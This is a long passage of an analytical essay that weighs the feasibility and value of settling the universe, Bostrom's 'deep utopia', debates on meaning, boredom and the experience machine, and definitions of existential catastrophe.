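Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can copy nature. This suggests that people could one day make conscious beings, since nature has done so, but those beings might have to be made of living cells. In that case, the energy of one star could still power about 2 × 10²⁵ brains at 20 watts each. Nobody knows how to keep a brain alive in a tank, and few people would call a galaxy of such brains an ideal future. Still, the calculation shows that ten billion people per star isn't a physical limit, even if consciousness has to be biological. That figure is closer to a guess about how much room people would want.

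Doubt about whether digital consciousness is possible has little effect on an expected value calculation. Someone who gives it a 1% chance still expects 10⁴³ lives from a settled supercluster, ten trillion times the biological total. The digital lives would become unimportant only if she put the chance well below one in 10¹⁵, and it is hard to see what could justify that much confidence. Whether such tiny probabilities should carry so much weight is not a question physics can answer.

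### How much of the universe is within reach

The Virgo Supercluster is a small part of what a civilisation might reach, but the expansion of space is speeding up, so the most distant galaxies recede too fast for anything sent from here to catch them. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a light signal leaving the Earth today could eventually reach galaxies now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. He calls this region the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can currently observe, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, at least a hundred million times as many as Bostrom counted.

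Astronomers often express this limit as a redshift, a measure of how much the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts it at about 1.8, so most of the galaxies in famous images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already out of reach. *A Map of the Universe*, an older survey, put it at 1.69, a difference too small to affect the argument.

Speed matters far more, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the speed. Ships that average a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as ships near the speed of light, or about 20 million galaxies. Anything slower than about 0.2% of the speed of light might never escape the Milky Way. Waiting eventually matters too, because in about 150 billion years the expansion of the universe will have cut off everything outside the Local Group, the 55 galaxies that gravity holds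 together with ours.

Explorers who travel more than halfway to the edge of the affectable universe can never return or send a message home. Only about 2 billion galaxies lie within that distance, so if a civilisation settled every galaxy it could reach, most of its settlements could never send a message back.

Bostrom's calculation uses only starlight, and Ord thinks a civilisation might do better. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. A civilisation could also get far more computation from the same energy by waiting, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature and the universe is cooling. In about 500 billion years the background temperature will be a trillionth of what it is now, which could in principle allow a trillion times as much computation. But the machines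 would have to run extremely slowly to stay cold, and it may be impossible to build hardware that works at such temperatures. Ord notes that other researchers question the whole approach. Most matter may also be hard to use, since about 98% of it is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread very thinly between the galaxies.

These limits assume the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on the model and that a replacement without accelerating expansion would require a new analysis. If the model is wrong, the size of the reachable region could be vastly different, but this would not affect whether anyone could reach the nearest star.

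### A design for reaching other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg describe how to take Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. They start with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which power machines that dig up rock and launch it into orbit. Automated factories there turn the rock into mirrors and other collectors, which beam energy back to Mercury to speed up the digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that turning rock into working collectors takes five years, that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, and that half the planet is usable. Because the growth is exponential, the machines would take Mercury apart in about 31 years, removing most of the mass in the last four.

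The swarm then powers launchers such as coilguns, which use magnetic fields to fire probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a rocket to slow it down on arrival and a "replicator", a machine that can build copies of itself and whatever else the settlement needs. Armstrong and Sandberg guess that a replicator might weigh 30 grams, because an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak tree. Their upper bound is 500 tonnes, from a conservative design published in 1980.

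| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Energy for all launches (30 g replicators) | Time to collect it | Time with 500-tonne replicators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ joules | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ joules | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

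The times are based on a swarm that captures a third of the Sun's output and launchers that waste half the energy they receive. Antimatter probes reach fewer galaxies than Ord's 20 billion mainly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, and partly because coasting probes lose speed as space expands.

The energy estimate is the most convincing part of the design. Even if it were a million times too low, six hours would become less than 700 years, which is very short on a cosmic scale. Armstrong and Sandberg identify the rockets and the dust between galaxies as the weak points. Small errors matter there because they enter the calculation as exponents. Halving the efficiency of the fission rocket would raise the mass of each probe from about 31 tonnes to more than 9,000 tonnes.

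A grain of dust can destroy a probe moving at 99% of the speed of light, so Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 to each galaxy to be reasonably sure that one arrives. By their formula, if dangerous dust were ten times as common, the most distant galaxies would need more than 700 trillion probes each. At 80% of light speed, fewer than two probes per galaxy are enough, and ten times as much dust would raise that to at most about a thousand. The plan is therefore much more sensitive to errors in the dust estimate at 99% of light speed than at lower speeds.

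The replicator is harder to judge. An acorn grows with the help of a living planet's soil, air and rain, while a replicator would have to start on a bare asteroid after millions of years in the cold. Ord thinks a craft might last that long by resisting damage, repairing itself or carrying spare parts, but says this would take very impressive engineering. Nobody has built a machine of any size that can make a complete copy of itself from raw rock.

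### Whether anyone would do it

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that settling the universe would take few enough resources for a small group to do it alone, and they don't expect a whole civilisation to devote itself to the task. Total utilitarians might want to spread happy lives, and some religious groups might want to spread their faith. Criminals or persecuted minorities might want to get so far away that nobody could ever catch them. A government might send "police probes" everywhere to stop them, or to keep alien civilisations from claiming the galaxies first. Others would go so that one disaster couldn't kill everyone.

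This is a good argument that somebody would launch probes, because preventing a launch would require everyone capable of one to hold back indefinitely. It is a much weaker argument that the probes would lead to 10³⁸ lives a century. Police probes could leave every galaxy empty, and people who want to escape or survive need only a few stars. Of the groups on the list, only the utilitarians have a reason to fill the universe with as many good lives as possible.

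The design may also be harder to carry out than it seems. If humans could do it, so could any similar civilisation elsewhere. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than 2.5 million galaxies, yet nobody has seen any sign of them. Intelligent life may be extremely rare, which would leave more room for humanity. Civilisations may destroy themselves first, or probes may be here but well hidden. Or intergalactic travel may not work. Armstrong and Sandberg find that last explanation hard to accept because the obstacle would have to stop every species, whatever technology it invented. But a physical obstacle would do that. If dust destroys fast probes, for example, it would destroy them no matter which species built them.

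### The case against settling space

The best-known sceptics write mostly about people living on Mars. In *A City on Mars* (2023), Kelly and Zach Weinersmith, a biologist and a cartoonist, argue that settlement is much harder than its supporters admit and that the main difficulties are biological. Mars has a thin atmosphere and no global magnetic field, so settlers would need heavy shielding from radiation and might have to live underground. Its gravity is 38% of Earth's, and almost everything doctors know about long stays in space comes from weightless adults in low orbit. Nobody knows whether a woman could safely carry a child on Mars or whether the child would grow up healthy, and trying it to find out would mean experimenting on children.

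Settlers would also need a closed ecosystem that recycles their air, water and food. In the early 1990s, eight people spent two years sealed inside Biosphere 2, a greenhouse complex in Arizona. Even with outside help available, they went hungry, and the oxygen fell so far that the managers had to pump more in. To be independent, a settlement would have to make its own medicines, machine parts and computer chips, which takes the labour of millions of people on Earth.

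Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in physics, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that Mars wouldn't even work as a refuge. *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026), a hostile review of the book, quotes a passage in which Becker says that even after an asteroid impact like the one sixty-six million years ago, people would be safer staying on Earth than moving to the kind of base that Elon Musk wants to build, since "without supply missions from Earth, everyone on Mars would definitely die". This is surely right for a base that depends on supplies. After the impact, Earth would still have breathable air, liquid water and normal gravity, which Mars lacks.

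In his title, Becker mocks the idea that growth can go on for ever, and arithmetic supports him. Ord puts humanity's current power use at about 12 trillion watts. If it grew by 2% a year, humanity would need the Sun's entire output in about 1,600 years, the whole Milky Way's in about 2,900 and that of every star in the affectable universe in about 3,900. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so growth at anything like the present rate has to stop long before humanity spreads through the galaxy. This is a good objection to promises of endless growth, but it doesn't affect the figures in the table, which only require humanity to reach a high level and stay there.

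The sceptics' evidence and Armstrong and Sandberg's design conflict less than they seem to, because radiation, pregnancy and sealed greenhouses are problems for living bodies, and a 30-gram replicator doesn't carry any. But this way of avoiding the biological problems works best if digital minds are conscious. If they aren't, the machines would have to grow human beings and raise them in sealed habitats around each star, where the Weinersmiths' problems would return. The 10³⁰ biological lives in the table therefore depend on someone solving those problems.

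### Ćirković's reply

Ćirković answers that Becker confuses the first stage of a settlement with its permanent condition. He argues that any settlement will almost certainly depend on the Earth at first and almost certainly become independent later, and that starting sooner would end the dependence sooner. He compares Becker to a Sumerian engineer who has seen only stone wheels and concludes that lands without the right stone will always have to import wheels. He considers it the same mistake to judge every future Mars settlement by Musk's present plans.

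Ćirković is right that present plans can't show what will be possible in a thousand years. But his comparison with children assumes that the dependent stage will end, which he needs to prove before he can argue that starting early will end it sooner. Most children grow up, but research stations in Antarctica have relied on outside supplies for generations, even though they have breathable air and plenty of water. He refers readers to the engineer Robert Zubrin for the details, and dismisses the worries about radiation, cold and low gravity as "the same old canards" without answering them.

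Becker says that settling space and building superintelligent AI are impossible, and he warns against trying. These positions are consistent, because an attempt that fails can still do harm. Ćirković also accuses Becker of contradicting himself, arguing that nobody needs protection from vampires because vampires don't exist. But a country that spent a tenth of its income on hunting vampires would be poorer for it, and the hunters might hurt people.

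Ćirković has a better case against the critic Adam Kirsch, who wrote that no organic life form, even an enhanced one, will ever be durable enough for interstellar travel. Kirsch gives no argument for this and cites none of the technical literature, which goes back decades. Ord, whose judgement is more cautious and better supported, thinks such journeys would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans but does not call them impossible.

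### Whether AI could shorten the wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans, and that the effective computing power used to train the best systems is rising more than tenfold a year. Grba, by contrast, regards superintelligence as an assumption that its proponents have never justified. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower progress wherever research needs expensive or slow experiments, as in particle physics and drug development. In space research, AI might quickly improve the design of a probe or a self-copying factory, but a study of people who grow up in Martian gravity would take about twenty years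 however fast the computers were. The growth in AI's abilities is therefore better evidence that machines could soon be ready to leave the Earth than that people could. Faster progress would also make little difference to the total number of lives, since on Bostrom's figures even a century's delay would hardly reduce it.

### What evidence would settle the matter

Experiments could answer most of the engineering questions, and some would be fairly cheap. A crew could live in a sealed habitat on Earth for decades. Biologists could breed several generations of mammals in a rotating spacecraft that imitates Martian gravity before any couple risked having children on Mars. Engineers could try to build a self-copying factory on the Moon, for which NASA had a design in 1980. Better measurements of intergalactic dust would show how fast a probe can safely travel, and better measurements of the expansion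 of the universe would show how far it could get. Success would make settlement much more likely, but failure would be harder to interpret, because a better design might still work.

Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness. An accurate digital copy of a person would say it had feelings whether or not it did, because the original would say so. Whether such copies would be conscious makes the largest difference to the number of possible lives, but it may be the last question anyone can answer. A civilisation might therefore have to decide whether to build digital minds before it knows if they would be conscious.

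Even if all of this were certain, the result might not be good, because a star able to support 10²⁵ minds could support miserable ones as well as happy ones. Armstrong and Sandberg describe the rest of the universe as "otherwise empty and value-less", but someone who values untouched nature would disagree. Ord points out that settlements might drift so far from their founders' values that something very different would replace the original civilisation, and he thinks it is unclear whether that would be better or worse. Sending probes straight to their targets would reduce this drift, because only one or two rounds of copying would separate the founders from every settlement. But it would also give great power to whoever wrote the first probes' instructions, since any moral mistake in them could spread to billions of galaxies, most of them too far away for a correction to arrive in time.

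## Whether a technologically perfected life would be worth living

Whoever wrote those instructions would need some idea of what a good life out there would be like. People tend to picture paradise by removing their own troubles. Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockaigne, where walls were made of sausage and the sky rained cheese, according to Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life*. Many people now have more food than they can eat, yet they don't think they live in paradise, and some suffer from boredom instead. Perhaps a good life needs obstacles, in which case a technology that removed them all would take away something valuable.

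### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, supposes that humanity develops superintelligent AI safely and uses it well. He calls the result a "solved world" and asks what people would do there. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two ways human effort could lose its point. Under shallow redundancy, machines do virtually all the jobs, but people still have reasons to exercise, study and bring up their children. Under deep redundancy, even these activities have shortcuts. Tiny robots could condition a person's muscles while she slept, and an AI could edit her brain so that she woke up speaking Japanese. Machines might also look after children better than parents could, and Bostrom tells parents who would still do it themselves that "you would in fact be slightly harming your child" (quoted in Cuthbertson).

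Bostrom thinks shallow redundancy is a fairly superficial problem that people could solve by learning to enjoy leisure. Schools would teach conversation, games and the appreciation of art instead of preparing children for jobs. So far, people have mostly chosen to buy more things rather than work less. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would become four to eight times richer and scarcely need to work. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom estimates that they work perhaps 25% less. People spend much of the extra money trying to outdo each other, and no amount of growth can satisfy that desire for everyone, because two billionaires can't both own the longest yacht in the world. But this rivalry wouldn't give the billionaires much to do if machines designed and built the yachts.

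Deep redundancy is more troubling because practical needs give most lives their shape. Bostrom compares these needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. He also imagines a "plastic" world, in which people can alter their own minds as easily as their surroundings. Anyone there who felt useless could remove the feeling. The worry is that people might be happy but mistaken in believing that their lives were full of meaning.

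### What value could remain

Pleasure is the simplest good that would survive. Bostrom thinks people dismiss it too quickly because they picture an addict on a dirty mattress, and he suspects that many would change their minds if they could sample what mature technology could offer. He then adds "experience texture", meaning that people take pleasure in something worth attending to, such as beauty or a deep truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes how enhanced minds might enjoy art as far beyond present humans as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog.

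People could also set themselves artificial goals so that they can do things for the sake of doing them. A golfer, for example, wants to get a ball into eighteen holes by hitting it with a club herself, rather than by carrying it round and dropping it in, so no machine can achieve her goal for her.

Some people will want a purpose that they didn't make up, and Bostrom thinks other people can provide one. Suppose Ann cares about Ben, and Ben wants her to write the speech for his wedding herself. An AI might write a better speech, but it can't do what Ben wants. Traditions can work the same way, because a family can't keep them up by sending robots to perform its rituals. Astral Codex Ten finds some versions of this idea gimmicky, such as one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The wedding speech is more convincing because Ben wants to know what Ann thinks of him, and isn't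 trying to keep her busy. Still, there may not be enough purposes like this to fill a life of a thousand years.

Parenting is a harder case. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom says that a robot could be the better parent and still not replace the original one, because something would be lost if the existing relationship ended. This gives a mother a good reason not to hand over her six-year-old, but a weaker reason to raise a newborn herself, since a child raised by a robot from birth would have its existing relationship with the robot.

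Bostrom also suspects that there are "quiet values", which people overlook today because they have so much suffering to deal with, just as nobody sees the stars in daylight. His examples include honouring one's ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape. This may be right, but it is a conjecture, and he gives no argument that these values would ever matter much.

Hammerton reports that Bostrom considers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning in life, which says that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom concedes that people in deep utopia couldn't meet this condition, but he asks why loving and appreciating the good wouldn't be enough, and develops his own theory on which it can be enough. Hammerton says Bostrom shows that at least one plausible theory allows meaningful lives in utopia, but not that this theory is better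 than its rivals.

### Whether endless life becomes tedious

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in a 1973 essay, *The Makropulos Case*, that an endless human life would become unbearable. His example comes from a play by Karel Čapek, in which an elixir has kept Elina Makropulos at the age of 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored and indifferent to everything, so she refuses another dose and dies.

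Williams's argument depends on what he called categorical desires. Most desires, such as wanting a comfortable bed, matter to a person only if she goes on living. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a novel or see a child grow up, gives her a reason to stay alive. Williams thought that someone with a fixed character would eventually run out of things that could matter to her. If her character kept changing, she could acquire new desires, but the person living in that future might be so different that her present self has no reason to want it.

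John Martin Fischer replied in 1994, in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad*, that Williams overlooked repeatable pleasures. Climbing a mountain to prove that one can do it may satisfy only once, but people can keep enjoying good food, sex, music and prayer if they space them out and mix them. Fischer added that an endless life needn't always be interesting, since nobody expects that of an ordinary life. Bostrom makes a similar point in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, in which a woman drinks her 162,330th cup of tea on her 200th birthday. That is about 2.2 cups a day, and there is no obvious reason why this cup should be worth less than one she drank a century earlier.

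Williams could answer that people don't stay alive for pleasures like tea, which can be worth having whenever they come without being a reason to live for ever. This seems too strict, because many old people who have finished their great projects still want to live on for their friends, their garden and their breakfast. The difficulty about character is also less serious than Williams suggested. A ten-year-old usually has little interest in what she will care about at sixty, but most people don't think she would be better off dying before then.

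Technology could remove the feeling of boredom, but this might not be enough to make life worth living. Bostrom discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who rewires his brain to take great joy in carving chair legs and then makes hundreds of thousands of them. Peer is never bored, though his life is extremely boring. Whether that is bad for him depends on whether variety is good in itself or only because people enjoy it. People who think variety matters might also ration their discoveries, and Bostrom suggests saving some mysteries to solve later.

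Even if Williams is right, his argument counts against very long lives, not against a very long future. A civilisation could last a billion years while its members lived for ninety years, or until they chose to stop, as Elina was able to do. *A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a modest loss per life would be morally catastrophic across a population comparable to the number of stars. The total loss would be huge, but so would the total value. If tedium made every life 5% less good, the future would be 5% less good on the total view, whether it contained a billion lives or 10³⁸.

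### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain would believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. She could choose her experiences in advance, but once inside she wouldn't know that they weren't real. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with something deeper than a world other people have designed. If they are right to refuse, good experiences are not all that matters.

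Bostrom's utopia doesn't have to involve deception. Two people could walk through a real forest in constant bliss and know why they felt it. But Nozick's second device, the "result machine," comes closer to deep redundancy. It brings about in the real world whatever result a person would have produced. Someone who used it to produce a novel would be in contact with reality but would not have written the novel.

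Psychologists and philosophers have since asked why people refuse the original machine. One possible reason is status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested this in a 2010 paper by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along, by mistake, and could either stay or return to a real life they didn't remember. He told one group nothing about that life, another that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Dan Weijers tested Nozick's version in 2014, and Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared a machine with a pill in 2018.

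| Choice offered | Tested by | Share choosing the artificial experiences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plug into a machine | Weijers | 16% |
| Plug into a machine | Hindriks and Douven | 29% |
| Take a pill with similar effects | Hindriks and Douven | 53% |
| Stay in the machine, real life not described | De Brigard | 46% |
| Stay in the machine, or become a prisoner | De Brigard | 87% |
| Stay in the machine, or become a rich artist | De Brigard | 50% |

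If people cared only about living in reality, it shouldn't matter whether they started inside or outside the machine. About five in six of Weijers's participants refused to enter it, so a similar share of De Brigard's students should have wanted to leave it, but only about half did. Familiarity therefore seems to explain a good part of the refusal that Nozick relied on. It doesn't explain all of it, because about half the students would have given up everything they knew for a real life they had heard nothing about. Someone who cared only about her experiences would have had little reason to take that risk.

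De Brigard's groups had only about two dozen students each, so the difference between 46% and 50% is one student. The prison version also tests how much people dislike prison. Weijers tried to remove these distractions by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent time both in a machine and outside it, and the answers split almost evenly. He concluded that the thought experiment gives no strong evidence either way. Hindriks and Douven's pill suggests another distraction, which is that tanks and electrodes put people off. (When they offered a pill that improved people's general functioning and left them in touch with the world, 89% would take it.)

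Most professional philosophers still side with Nozick. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 77% said they would not enter the experience machine and 13% said they would. They have thought about the case longer than students have, but they also learned about it from teachers who presented it as a refutation of hedonism.

### Games and the loss of purpose

Bernard Suits gave an optimistic answer to the loss of purpose. In *The Grasshopper*, a philosophical dialogue from 1978, he defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A runner, for example, could reach the finish by cutting across the field, but she accepts the rule against it because she wants to run the race. Suits imagined a world where machines supply everything people want, and argued that playing games would be the only thing left to do and also the ideal way to live. People who built houses or did science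 there would be playing games too, since they could have had the results without the effort.

This means that deep redundancy needn't change what people do all day. A carpenter could go on making chairs, and they would be just as hard to make. The only difference would be that nobody needed them. The philosopher Thomas Hurka has argued that achieving something difficult is good in itself, but better still when the goal is worth achieving. On his view, a surgeon who saves a life achieves more than a chess player who wins an equally difficult game. People in Suits's world could still do difficult things, but they would have no patients to save. It would be perverse, though, to wish for more illness so that surgeons could have more meaningful lives.

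John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, discusses a different objection in *The Utopia of Games* (2018), a post on his blog *Philosophical Disquisitions*. Christopher Yorke had argued that nobody can say what these games would be like. Suits ruled out harm, which seems to exclude boxing, and bad behaviour, which seems to exclude games of deception. He also ruled out boredom, and Yorke thought that players with endless time would exhaust even chess. Danaher replies that advanced medicine could repair a boxer's injuries, and that bluffing isn't lying when everyone has agreed to a game of bluff. People can enjoy a game until they solve it, then move on to another. Yorke also argued that only posthumans could understand a world without practical needs, because creatures who must eat and avoid boredom still have such needs. But Suits only needs a world where hardly anyone has to work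 to meet them.

Astral Codex Ten raises a more serious problem for sport. If scientists could always calculate from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she could lift in two years, there would be little point in holding the competition. Machines being better than people is a different problem. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades without putting people off chess, because nobody knows which of two human players will win. Athletes could agree not to look at the predictions, but they would have to trust one another, and the rules would have to say which bodies count as fair.

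In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher defends a future built largely around games. He argues that people should welcome the end of paid work because their jobs make many of them miserable, but he worries that they could become passive if machines make the discoveries and solve the moral problems. People could try to keep up by merging with the machines, which he calls the cyborg utopia. He prefers the virtual utopia, where people give up on being useful and pursue skill, friendship and virtue in settings where little of practical importance depends on the outcome. They needn't be in a computer simulation, and unlike someone in Nozick's experience machine, they make real choices among real people and know what they are actually doing.

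Danaher's answer is convincing for people who already love a craft or a sport, but it offers much less to someone who finds meaning in having others depend on her. Suits seems to have felt this difficulty too. Near the end of his dialogue, the Grasshopper has a vision in which people in utopia discover that they have only been playing games, decide that such lives are hardly worth living, and persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than machine-made ones.

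### How much people say they want

All these arguments rely on philosophers' sense of what people want. *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, 2018) asked people directly. It surveyed 2,392 adults in nine places, including Peru and Japan, and then 6,874 in 27 countries. Of the second group, 5,650 passed checks on where they lived and whether they were paying attention. Participants chose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100, and also gave their ideal IQ and lifespan.

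The average answers on the scales mostly fell between 70 and 80. In the first survey, more than a third of participants chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose the maximum for happiness. The average ideal IQ was about 123. Half the participants wanted to live no longer than 90 if they aged normally. If they could take a pill that kept them young for ever, the median ideal lifespan rose only to 120, and just 29% wanted to live for ever.

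Ideals also varied with culture. Hornsey and colleagues expected more moderate answers in places where traditions such as Buddhism, Confucianism and Hinduism have taught people to see good and bad as intertwined and always changing. In the larger survey, people in those places averaged 72 on the five scales, compared with 78 elsewhere. With the pill, their median ideal lifespan was 100 years, compared with 150. The Philippines and Indonesia, Asian countries where those traditions aren't the main influence, had some of the highest ideals. That counts against the explanation that Asian participants simply avoid the ends of a scale.

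Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, also found large differences between countries. They reanalysed two datasets, covering 7,167 people from 41 countries and 12,819 from 49, in which people had rated how satisfied an ideal or perfect person would be with life. These ratings were higher in countries that were richer, more individualistic and better educated, even after allowing for how satisfied people there were with their own lives. Krys and colleagues conclude that aiming for the greatest possible happiness is largely a Western ideal.

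Krys and colleagues found lower ideals in Latin America than in north-western Europe, but in Hornsey and colleagues' larger survey, the five Latin American countries average about 79, while Germany, Ireland, Sweden and the United Kingdom average about 76. Both results could be correct, because one team asked about several goods in the participant's own life and the other asked about a perfect person's satisfaction. But if the order of the regions changes with the question, neither survey can have measured a single fixed idea of perfection.

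The wording matters in other ways too. The top of Hornsey and colleagues' happiness scale was "only happiness, no sadness ever", so someone who chose 80 may have wanted to be able to grieve for a friend, not to have less joy. The question about IQ came with a diagram that described 160 as exceptionally gifted, which would make 123 look ambitious. People may also picture a slightly better version of the life they know. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, tells of a tribe that believes the afterlife is like ordinary life except that the cows give more milk, though he can't vouch for the story.

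These surveys are good evidence against the assumption that everybody wants as much as possible of every good thing. What they show about value depends on what makes a life good for the person living it. If getting what she wants makes her life good, then someone who wants to live 90 years may not benefit from having her life extended to 900. If the quality of her experience makes it good, she may be wrong about what would be best for her, as Bostrom thinks people are about pleasure. The experience machine has the same limitation, since a father might refuse to plug in because his children need him, while believing that he would be better off inside.

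Preferences matter for another reason, whichever theory is true. Giving a thousand years of bliss to people who had asked for a long life with some sadness in it would override their choice.

### Nozick's framework for many utopias

Perhaps people who want such different things shouldn't all live in the same ideal society, as Nozick concluded in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He listed dozens of people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Frank Sinatra, and thought no one kind of society could be best for all of them. He also agreed with Berlin that no community can have every good at once. He proposed a framework in which people form whatever communities they like, such as a commune or a monastery, try to persuade others to join, and leave when they want to, but may not force their ideal on anyone. People would find out which communities suit them by trying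 them, so nobody would have to design the best society in advance.

The framework avoids much of what Popper feared about blueprints, and it suits a solved world in some ways. Danaher thinks virtual environments could make it more practical, because people could create new communities without competing for land. The framework could also include places without the technology. Astral Codex Ten highlights Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse on Everest really can die. But this creates a problem if she changes her mind on the way down and calls for help. If rescuers come, the danger wasn't real, but if they don't, the community is holding her to a choice she no longer makes, the kind of thing a right to leave is supposed to prevent.

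Children make this worse, since they don't choose where they are born. Nozick recognised that a community might keep them ignorant of the alternatives, and that the framework would need a central authority to protect children and to stop aggressive communities from conquering their neighbours. That authority would have to decide what every child should learn and what counts as force, and people who disagree about the good life will disagree about those questions too. Digital minds would make the problem extreme, because someone could fill a community with beings designed never to want to leave.

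Deep redundancy also weakens one of Nozick's arguments. He thought competition for members would stop communities from exploiting people. If a community gave a doctor less than she was worth to it, another would offer her more. But where machines do everything better, nobody's skills are worth anything to a community, and people can offer only their company. A right to leave does little to protect someone no other community wants, unless that person also owns enough to live alone.

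The framework gives people what they choose, which is the best outcome only if they choose well. Someone who thinks Peer is wasting his life on woodworking won't be reassured if a whole galaxy of people choose to do the same.

### Where the dispute stands

Hammerton mainly objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh the goods of deep utopia against one another. Life there could be excellent if pleasure can make up for a lack of purpose, but the lack of purpose could ruin it if each is worth little without the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill's model similarly allows a single flaw to ruin a whole future. Two people could therefore agree on everything that would happen in a solved world and still disagree about whether it would be good.

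Asking the inhabitants might not help, because people who had altered their own minds would presumably approve of the result, as Peer does. Their approval would be evidence of a good life only if the alteration hadn't damaged their judgement. People today have to judge a life they have never tried. Astral Codex Ten questions whether anyone who had read Bostrom's book could write a story set in deep utopia whose characters seemed, from outside, to be leading happy and meaningful lives. Cuthbertson reports that Bostrom would rather ask which trajectory is best than which final state is best. On a gradual path, people could give up their burdens a few at a time and stop if they began to miss them, as long as they hadn't already altered their minds so that they couldn't miss anything.

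## Whether falling permanently short counts as an existential catastrophe

People who work toward an ideal society step by step may stop permanently at a society they like, well short of the best they could have reached. Whether that would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on why they didn't reach the ideal. It may never have been possible, some event may have ruled it out, or it may have remained possible but nobody chose it.

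One example can cover all of these cases. Give extinction a value of 0 and the best future anyone hopes for a value of 100. Suppose that humanity in fact spends the rest of its existence in a peaceful, comfortable society with a value of 10. At the start, well-informed people saw a 40% chance of the better future and a 60% chance of the comfortable one, so the expected value was

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46.

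### An ideal that was never possible

Suppose the better future needed conscious digital minds, which people thought had a 40% chance of being possible but which can't exist. In that case, humanity got the best future it could have had. This isn't an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, which compares an outcome with what was feasible, or on Ord's, because there was no further potential to destroy. But less was at stake than people thought. They would have valued a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk at 0.46 points, when it was worth 0.1.

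Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, define an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". If expected value depended on people's beliefs, a discovery could count as a catastrophe. For example, if a scientist proved that digital minds can't be conscious, everyone's estimate of the future's value would fall from 46 to 10, a loss of 78%, but it would be odd to call the proof a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord can avoid this because they use objective probabilities. The objective chance of conscious digital minds was zero all along, so the proof doesn't change the expected value.

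Greaves prefers probabilities based on the available evidence, so she needs another solution. She imagines a dictatorship that has taken over the world and secretly has AI that will keep it in power forever. The public hopes to overthrow it, then discovers that it can't. Greaves thinks the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery merely revealed it. Her method, called counterfactual imaging, is to ask what an event would cause while holding fixed everything it can't affect. A proof can't change which minds are possible, so on this method the expected value stays at 46.

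### An ideal that an event rules out

Now suppose that humanity had a 40% chance of reaching the better future. Then the world's governments adopt a constitution that bans further technological change, and they put machines that nobody can switch off in charge of enforcing it. This makes the society with a value of 10 permanent.

On Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, this is an existential catastrophe because the value of the best future still open to humanity has fallen from 100 to 10. This holds even if everyone voted for the constitution. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants, and he counts the danger of choosing unwisely as an existential risk even if everyone agrees on the wish.

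The constitution reduces expected value from 46 to 10, a loss of 78%. If expected value is what matters, this is an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50% but not at one of 90%, and Greaves considers both thresholds reasonable.

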